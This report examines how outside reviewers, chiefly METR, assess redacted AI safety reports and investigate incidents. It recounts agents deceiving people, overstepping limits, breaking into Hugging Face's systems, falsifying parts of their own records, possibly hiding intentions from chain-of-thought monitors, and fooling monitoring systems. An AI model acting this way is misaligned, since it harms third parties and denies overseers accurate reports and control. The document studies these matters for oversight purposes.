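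METR recommended one change, which was for Anthropic to summarise the redacted information on how it ruled out a dramatic jump in capability from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to Opus 4. Part of Anthropic's case was that there had been no such jump, and that Opus 4.1 was close to Opus 4. If a new model is only modestly more capable than one that people have used widely without disaster, that experience is some evidence that the new model is safe too.

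According to the final public report, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" between the models, along with some details about Opus 4.1. Effective compute measures how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. The estimate itself was not made public. METR said that the estimate and the details about Opus 4.1 were the only redacted material that affected its assessment of the report.

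The summary helped by telling readers where the argument depended on information they could not see, and that an outsider had seen it, but it did not let them check the argument. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusions also apply to Opus 4.1. It had to take the compute estimate on trust because it could not verify the figure directly, and the public had to trust METR's reading of that figure.

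#### The assurance checklist

The checklist that METR sent Anthropic near the start of the review contained ten assumptions. For each one, the company had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Among other things, the list asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability;
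- the model had no surprising features, such as an unusual way of learning after release, that METR did not know about;
- nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, even in early versions;
- METR could get performance from the model close to the best that the company had seen internally.

METR published the questions but could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. This limits what readers can learn from the checklist, but the checklist still gives Anthropic a reason to be accurate, because a false answer to a specific written question is much harder to excuse than an omission. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

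Anthropic posted an open call for employees to volunteer for interviews with METR, and METR could also contact other staff privately. METR completed only one interview, which is weak evidence about a large company, particularly if that person volunteered. METR also asked whether any employee had raised concerns through the company's whistleblowing process. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage.

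The follow-up question about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, produced the most useful result. After Anthropic corrected its first answer, METR used the new information to challenge the report's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide bad intentions while doing complex tasks. METR replied that training might have taught the model not to write such intentions down, in which case a clean chain of thought would be less reassuring. METR considered this a significant issue, but it did not change METR's conclusion.

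Anthropic also published some information about these training pressures in the documentation for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The review led the company to correct its account and tell the public more about a safety problem, but neither result involved a redaction.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic revised its report in response. The process improved the report, but readers saw only the issues that remained.

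### The Opus 4.6 reviews of March 2026

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, was already public when METR's official review began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the report's publication to 10 February. METR started work on 11 February, from what it describes as a draft with proposed redactions, and published its findings on 12 March. Until then, readers had the redacted report and Anthropic's promise, in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, that it would show the full text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

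According to the same passage, Anthropic's technical employees could read the redacted text. This is a modest safeguard, because many people inside the company could notice if a stated reason was false. It does not replace an outside reviewer, though, because employees' jobs may depend on keeping quiet.

#### Five redactions and their labels

Each of the report's five redactions had a footnote giving a reason, and four of the footnotes cited intellectual property. METR thought these labels were appropriate on the whole but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive.

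The difference is bigger than METR's mild wording suggests. "Intellectual property" implies that the company is protecting something it invented, while "commercially sensitive" could also cover a business plan, a customer's name or an embarrassing fact. METR saw the passage and did not object to its removal, so there is no particular reason to suspect that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing. Still, a reader who relied on the footnote alone would have misunderstood what was missing.

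The fifth redaction was the one labelled as being for public safety. METR would have added "operational security" to the label, which suggests that publishing the text could also weaken the company's defences. The two reasons often overlap. For instance, details of how a company monitors its models could help a thief as well as someone who wanted the models to misbehave.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside, but did not say which one. METR's review of the revised report that Anthropic sent on 3 March repeats this remark word for word, so Anthropic had apparently not acted on it by then. METR can only recommend disclosures, not require them, though in the pilot Anthropic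 had added a summary when METR asked for one.

#### What METR learned outside the report

The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Its private correspondence with Anthropic mattered more. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. It did not judge whether the answers belonged in Anthropic's report, but it did publish some of them in its own review:

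| Subject | Anthropic's public report | What METR added from private correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| A test of whether the model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention | Opus 4.6 was significantly stronger than earlier models | The experiments had methodological problems, and the model probably does worse than reported |
| An automated scan for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power | The scan failed on a "small minority" of tasks | It failed on 4 per cent, and a basic human review found those tasks no more worrying than the rest |
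| A test of whether the model can misbehave too rarely for testers to notice | Anthropic had no confidence in the results, because it had not got the model's best performance | The model's performance was low |
| Refusals to help with AI safety research | The model did significantly better than earlier ones | Anthropic explained the cause, and METR dropped its objection |

These were omissions, so no black bars marked them in the public report. The error in the side-task result made the model look more dangerous than it probably was, so Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide it. Afterwards, METR was a little less worried about the model but a little more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. A reader could not have drawn that second conclusion from the public report.

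The entry on refusals gives readers much less information. METR asked why the model's behaviour had changed and was satisfied with the answer, but the public never learned it. METR was honest in marking such cases as resolved by private correspondence, though the reader still has to trust both that a good explanation exists and that METR was right to accept it.

#### Two versions of the review

METR reviewed the February and March versions of the report separately. In the March version, Anthropic had addressed two of the significant issues METR raised and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that the report did not clearly specify what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the February review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

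Publishing both reviews with a list of their differences lets readers see which objections Anthropic answered by changing its text and which it did not. Readers had no such record in the H5N1 case. METR's main objection, which remained, was that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, so the tests could have missed other kinds of bad behaviour.

### The May 2026 review of automated research

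In May METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development (R&D) was very low. An AI that could do the work of AI researchers might advance the field faster than people could make it safe. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says almost nothing about redactions. It states that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific ones. It also notes that the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out. The contents list of Anthropic's report includes an entry that reads "Appendix redacted", with no title, but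 METR's review gives no opinion on it.

The staff survey was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate its researchers' work. Sixteen employees considered whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

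That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR suggested saying that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and that one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, so it again published two reviews, one written as if the correction had been made.

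METR had also seen the survey form, which readers had not. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Staff learned from the title and opening line that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

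In March, METR worried that Anthropic might have pressured the five employees in the follow-up conversations. It was less concerned after reading private summaries of those conversations, because it saw no reason to think that any pressure had been strong.

METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion, because its own tests suggested the same and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating an important field of research. Readers can check much of this evidence without METR's access. The same reasoning would not work for a model that nobody outside the company had used.

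### Publication review and the veto

Anthropic read each of METR's reviews before publication under their mutual nondisclosure agreement. METR considered this a reasonable expectation in 2025, given how sensitive the material was.

The 2026 terms gave Anthropic more explicit powers. Its editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed anything. While the review process was a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR wrote that it wanted to move towards limiting Anthropic's publication review to redactions, but the veto still applied to the May review.

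Anthropic's check led to one edit in March and none in May. Anthropic had argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities for the older model's good record to count in the newer one's favour. METR disagreed, partly because of what the company had told it privately about changes in scale and training. In the March edit, made during publication review, METR rephrased this criticism to reveal less about those changes.

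METR classed the issue as minor and said that the removed information was not important to any of its major conclusions. Readers are still in a difficult position, because Anthropic says the models are similar, while the only outsider known to have been told about the differences says they are too large for strong reassurance but cannot say how large. The redactions that METR found material in the pilot also concerned how much Anthropic had scaled up its models. This problem will keep recurring when a developer argues that its models are similar but withholds how much they differ.

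The veto is harder to assess, because the public cannot read what was vetoed. Anthropic evidently did not use it against ordinary criticism, since METR was able to publish its verdict that the evidence was inadequate. But METR knew about the veto while writing and had good reason to want the pilot to continue. Outsiders could not tell whether this affected its wording, and METR might not be able to tell either.

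The veto is less dangerous because Anthropic's terms allowed METR to say publicly, at any point in the process, that it was reviewing the report. If METR announced a review and then published nothing, people would ask why. This protection works only if METR is willing to make the announcement, and even then readers would not know what the review had found. It would be better if METR had the right to publish at least its verdict, such as whether it agreed with the report's conclusion, even if Anthropic blocked the rest.

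### Trade secrets rather than hazards

The redactions that METR endorsed mostly protected Anthropic's business. In the pilot they concerned training methods and differences between models, and in March four of the five concerned intellectual property or commercial sensitivity. METR is well qualified to recognise such material because its staff understand how companies build AI models. Its statements that the labels were broadly accurate and that the company marked its redactions deserve a good deal of trust, because an error would embarrass METR and any of the many Anthropic employees with access to the full text could notice it.

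METR's view that Anthropic struck a reasonable balance in withholding the effective compute estimate is more open to dispute. A company has an interest in keeping its methods from rivals, but the public has an interest in knowing how fast AI models are growing, which the estimate would have helped to show. A reader who gives more weight to public oversight could accept everything METR reported about the redacted passages and still think Anthropic should have published the number.

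People most often propose expert review for redacted text that could help someone build a weapon, and METR's reviews provide very little evidence about that case. METR did not assess the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report, and wrote that it lacked the relevant expertise. Only one of the five redactions in March cited public safety. METR's approval of Anthropic's redactions therefore does not show that it has approved any on weapons.

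AI safety researchers outside the two organisations praised the pilot for the amount of access, the marked redactions and the fact that METR's questions had uncovered a mistake. One of them added that the process might work less well once a model seemed really dangerous, because the company would be under more pressure, and that the company could also choose a biased reviewer. This is a fair warning, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks were very low, which left the company little reason to fear a reviewer's conclusions.

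When METR announced the pilot review, it said that it had needed to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its current methods would not withstand a developer determined to game them. The corrections so far show that outside questions can catch honest mistakes, but because Anthropic answered questions and admitted its errors when asked, they provide little evidence of how METR would fare against a company that lied.

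METR has ways to check a developer's claims besides reading its documents. The March review recommended that Anthropic have people attack its monitoring systems to test them. Two weeks later, METR published the results of such an exercise, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR reported that the exercise found several new vulnerabilities, which a comparison of redacted and unredacted text would not have revealed.

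Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not done so and urged it to request one next time. METR did later publish reviews of two sections of the report, on misalignment in October 2026 and on automated R&D in November.

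## METR's four-company report and the incident investigations of 2026

In the Anthropic reviews, METR commented on documents that the company had written and redacted. In February 2026, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which it wrote the report itself and the companies decided which of their confidential information it could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May.

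METR examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it robust against a serious effort by the company to find it and shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

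### How the companies took part

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out the plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, so a review tied to a product launch can miss the most capable ones.

The pilot had four steps:

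1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous.
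4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

The last step was the biggest change because none of the four companies could block the report over an unwelcome conclusion, although they could withhold facts. Anthropic still had a veto over METR's separate review of Anthropic's own risk report, published the same month.

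METR still depended on the companies for some of its evidence. It thought that monitoring the models' written reasoning would probably work. One reason, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for supporters, was that the companies said they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer to a related question in 2025 had needed correcting. A statement about redactions would not alert readers to such an error, because a mistaken answer is not a redaction.

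### One sentence about redactions

At the top of the report, METR wrote in a one-sentence "redaction summary statement" that no redacted information from any participating company was "important to our conclusions", except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. With this statement, METR tells readers that they are not unknowingly missing the main evidence, but each part of it has limits.

With the opening exception, "except where explicitly noted", the sentence can be true even if the companies removed a great deal of important material, as long as METR marks each case somewhere in the text. Someone who reads only the first page cannot tell how many exceptions there are, if any.

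"Redacted information" means information that METR learned but a company kept out of the report. It does not include anything the company never told METR.

METR judged which redactions were "important to our conclusions". It says in a footnote that it noted redactions only if it considered them "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective decision. It adds that the companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, but that it did not think these removals needed a note. Readers therefore know that some supporting evidence is missing, but not where it was removed or how much.

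The conclusions were also broad. Suppose one company had switched off its monitoring for a month and asked METR not to publish that fact. Anyone judging that company would want to know it, but it might hardly affect a conclusion about what agents at four companies could plausibly do, so METR could truthfully treat the redaction as unimportant.

The sentence is only about materiality. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, it does not address whether the companies had good reasons for their redactions.

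METR calls a statement "qualified" if METR has to use it to warn readers about a redaction. It explained the idea more fully in August, in the first of its incident investigations. The statement at the top of the report shows whether the company removed something important that it and METR could not agree how to describe in the text. A qualified statement in May would have meant that the report had a significant gap and that METR could not properly describe what was missing.

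### A stronger warning in November

METR gave a much stronger warning on 5 November 2026, when it published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR told the public they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

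Some of the redactions affected central claims. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. METR also reported no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next year, although it was not confident about this. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks too. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. This makes the redactions a greater loss, because other experts might have read the evidence differently.

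Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons apply to the same details, so the content of the redactions does not show how much safety motivated them.

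*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's full redaction statement in German. According to that version, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in a table or elsewhere in the text. If so, the sentence from May would also have been true in November, but it would have given readers no hint that most of the best evidence was gone. Such a statement is much more useful if it also gives a rough idea of how much the company removed.

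In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated more plainly that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and that it had redacted nothing. They changed some wording and improved a method after the company's feedback, but did not change their conclusions. Readers could see what power the company had and whether it had used it. The review also shows that the May report had not ended company veto power, though its authors expected different terms in future.

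### Silent exit and the claims METR left out

METR wrote that the four-company pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling anyone. The published list of participants therefore doesn't show whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a report on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is.

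The option to exit silently could also affect what METR wrote about the companies that stayed. They could still leave after METR had done most of the work, so METR had a reason not to antagonise them. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

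An unnamed reader commented below the online summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This seems right about the pilot, since a company that refused to take part would lose some good publicity, and one that left silently would not have to explain why.

METR anticipated such worries and said that it stood by its claims and conclusions. The findings give this some support, because a company would not choose to advertise them. METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. It also reported that the staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems had disabled or fooled them with modest effort. And METR disclosed the pilot's own weaknesses, most of which it could have kept quiet about.

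METR can stand by everything it published and still have left out something the public should know. Any careful editor would cut a claim that is both weak and marginal, but METR may have demanded more evidence for claims a company would dislike than for claims it would welcome, perhaps without noticing. To find out, someone with no stake in future access would have to compare the private reports with the public one.

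Avoiding comparisons also had drawbacks. Bad news about four companies at once embarrasses none of them very much, and it does not help a customer or regulator work out which one has the weakest monitoring. But METR may have got more information this way, since a company that expects to rank last has a good reason not to take part.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The result appeared on 26 August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

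Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and was under contract to METR. METR and Redwood wrote one report together and each posted it, so their agreement is not a second check on the findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, nevertheless referred to technical reports from two independent firms.

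#### Seven questions and eighteen days

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had recently proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

The agreement did not allow the investigators to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. An outsider might consider these questions more important than the ones it covered. The agreed dates also excluded serious events, since OpenAI had said publicly that its agents went on to compromise more of the company's own infrastructure after 13 July.

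Within these limits, access improved during the investigation. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, after they reported gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and ended with about 1,300, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could have left them with the incomplete data if it had wanted a weak report.

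They could not run the internal model responsible for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording for describing each redaction. The summary statement at the top was almost the same as the one in May. OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Readers cannot tell how much milder these changes made the report.

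The private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Paraphrasing matters more here than it would for a technical figure, because the investigators were trying to establish what the agents had been thinking, and small differences in wording can change how deliberate an action seems.

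OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, which anyone trying to explain the agents' behaviour would want. But how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, so the investigators drew no conclusions about it for which the missing details could be important. A company that restricts the questions an investigation covers therefore also limits which redactions can count as important.

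#### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, for much of the analysis. The model made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so the investigators warned that their account might be too charitable to the agents.

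OpenAI attested that the records were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But they estimated that the agents themselves had falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of the records, so even an unredacted record may be wrong in places.

In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers on the discussion forum LessWrong argued over how independent the work had been. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another said that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. This commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Others answered that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that the report was much better than the company's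 own account alone.

The investigators conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that they had known they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted and how they handled redactions. Like METR in May, they stood by their conclusions. The people who did the analysis can fairly be called independent, since OpenAI neither employed nor paid them, though it did provide about $400,000 worth of free model use. But OpenAI had a great deal of control over the questions, the dates and the supply of evidence.

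### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it was planning an independent review with METR. On 9 September it announced a signed agreement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The published terms are broader than OpenAI's, but they leave out an important point:

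| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days at first, six in the end | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Records | From a period that OpenAI chose | Wide-ranging, including records from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers spoke with the investigators | Employees may share confidential information |
| Control over the text | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary of the agreement |
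| Result | Report on 26 August 2026 | None on METR's list of updates as of 23 November 2026 |

Without seeing the redaction terms, outsiders cannot tell how much of what METR learns will reach the public. The November review showed that an evaluator can have very good access and still have to leave out most of its best evidence.

Anthropic found the fourth incident before METR's inquiry began. While collecting records for METR in August, it discovered that its original search of about 141,000 records had missed some in which a model had internet access, and these led it to the incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

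Anthropic had also changed its explanation by September. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation. It now thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. METR can test this revised account against the same records.

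The eight weeks following the announcement ended on 4 November. When METR published its review of Anthropic's automated research the next day, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that the review was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. METR's list of updates is incomplete, since it also omits the four-company report and the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic had said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, so a delay would not be suspicious in itself.

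## Chemical, biological and cyber results in AI reports: who sees what is withheld

Most of the passages that METR agreed Anthropic should withhold were trade secrets. A company has a stronger case for secrecy when it tests whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. METR did not review the weapons sections of Anthropic's February 2026 report and lists no review of the weapons section in the August report.

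### The dangerous parts of a weapons test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test a model for misuse. Developers can run automated tests, ask specialists to draw harmful help out of the model, or compare people who have the model with people who don't. All three produce some material that would help an attacker and a good deal that would not:

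| Part of the test | Usually safe to print | May need withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Their number, format and difficulty | The pathogens, targets and procedures they name |
| Answers | Average and best scores, with a margin of error | A correct laboratory protocol or working attack code |
| Grading | Who graded, by what rules, and how often they agreed | An answer key that amounts to instructions |
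| Human comparison | How many people took the test, their training, time and scores | What they wrote |
| Failures | How often the model failed or refused | The step that defeated it, or the trick that defeated its safeguards |

Details about where a model fails need careful handling because an attacker could use them to learn which steps the model can handle and which need other help. But a company that redacts the number of test questions and cites public safety is almost certainly applying that reason too broadly. A score close to a danger threshold is a less clear case, because publishing it can slightly increase risk by drawing attackers' attention to the model.

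Companies can also safely describe the attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that more specific descriptions would make a test's assumptions easier to scrutinise. One such assumption is that novices will fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on this assumption may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. Other experts may disagree, because making an explosive differs from growing a virus, but they can debate the company's assumption only if the company publishes it.

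Cyber results often become less sensitive with time. A description of a software flaw is most dangerous before the flaw is repaired, so a company could promise to restore the redacted passage afterwards, much as the journal planned to release the botulinum sequence once an antitoxin existed. Some cyber results need no redaction because they are informative without helping anyone carry out an attack. For example, in the model card for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, OpenAI reported that no model could solve any scenario in a simulated network attack, unaided or with hints.

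### The STREAM standard

STREAM turns this distinction into a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which ability and which kind of attacker the test concerns, what score would be reassuring, and a sample question.
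- **Test construction, grading and scoring:** how many questions there are, who wrote the answer key and how the graders worked.
- **Model elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to get the best performance.
- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline performance:** how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison.
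- **Results interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and whether its staff disagreed.

A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The points measure only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer loses no points for leaving out a sensitive detail if it follows their advice to share the detail with an independent party and publish that party's statement. They ask only for "an attestation relevant to this information" and don't otherwise specify the statement's wording.

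In their sample text, an invented developer says it tested 12 threat scenarios it cannot describe, and that six government biosecurity experts independently confirmed its risk rating. This is a secondhand account of what the experts concluded. In the botulinum case, a journal's editors made a similar secondhand claim about government approval, and it was wrong. Readers would be much better off with a statement written and signed by the experts.

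### One criterion worked through

The details covered by the elicitation criterion can be hazardous, and they can also change the result. In another of the standard's invented examples, a model averages 47.3 per cent under ordinary conditions. With additional software, more computing resources and the best of five attempts, it averages 63.7 per cent. If the developer had decided that any score below 60 was reassuring, it would clear the model on the first score but not on the second.

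The developer can publish most of what a reader needs to know about how it tested the model. The sample text includes the maximum length of an answer, the time allowed for it, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model, and the effort spent on elicitation, which was six researchers working for eight weeks. The developer might withhold the exact prompts that got past the safeguards, or the data it used to retrain the model for the test.

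An attestation that only said "the elicitation was rigorous" would not be much use. It should tell readers:

- which version of the report and which withheld files the reviewer read;
- whether the developer used the strongest methods the reviewer knows of;
- whether any withheld run produced a higher score than the published one;
- whether each withheld detail was hazardous, or only valuable to a competitor;
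- what the reviewer asked for and did not get.

The last item matters because reviewers may not receive everything either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that full test transcripts could do harm if an outside evaluator misused or leaked them. It suggests that companies redact sensitive information that is not central to the results, or send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. These precautions are sensible, but reviewers could still have to accept some claims without being able to check them, as the NSABB's members did with part of the intelligence briefing.

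A developer can also help the reviewer by committing to its test plan in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, mentions publishing a hash, or checksum, of an unpublished test plan. If the developer publishes the hash before the test, a reviewer who later sees the plan can confirm that nobody changed the threshold afterwards. The scheme also asks developers to explain how they weigh transparency against misuse when deciding what to disclose.

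### Three reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to meet it.

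Two analysts usually scored each test separately, though only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. All three authors then discussed the scores and invited the companies to object. The authors had helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that it was needed, but they published their reasons for each score.

The comparison counts 23 criteria in all, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly, and eight fully. The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-protocol test, and 8 of 22 for a set of long biological questions. By the same count, the best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-reported test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

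No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues emphasized that the reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Safety concerns could partly explain the first two omissions, although a company can black out the dangerous words in a sample question. They don't explain the third well, because stating which results would have caused alarm doesn't teach anyone how to make a weapon.

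Some of the missing facts were already public. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test. Even so, the added scores make the model look considerably more capable than it did in the company's chart.

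The o3 report shows how much the format of a test can matter. On a virology test with one correct choice per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped to create the test, later recommended a harder format that requires the model to pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, so the newer model had improved. OpenAI can't be blamed for not following advice that came out later, and it disclosed the format it used. If it had withheld the format for safety reasons, readers could not have known why the two models seemed equal.

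The Claude report describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Keeping the questions private is reasonable, but the report doesn't include even a redacted example, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

Three reports from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

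### What some 2026 reports disclose

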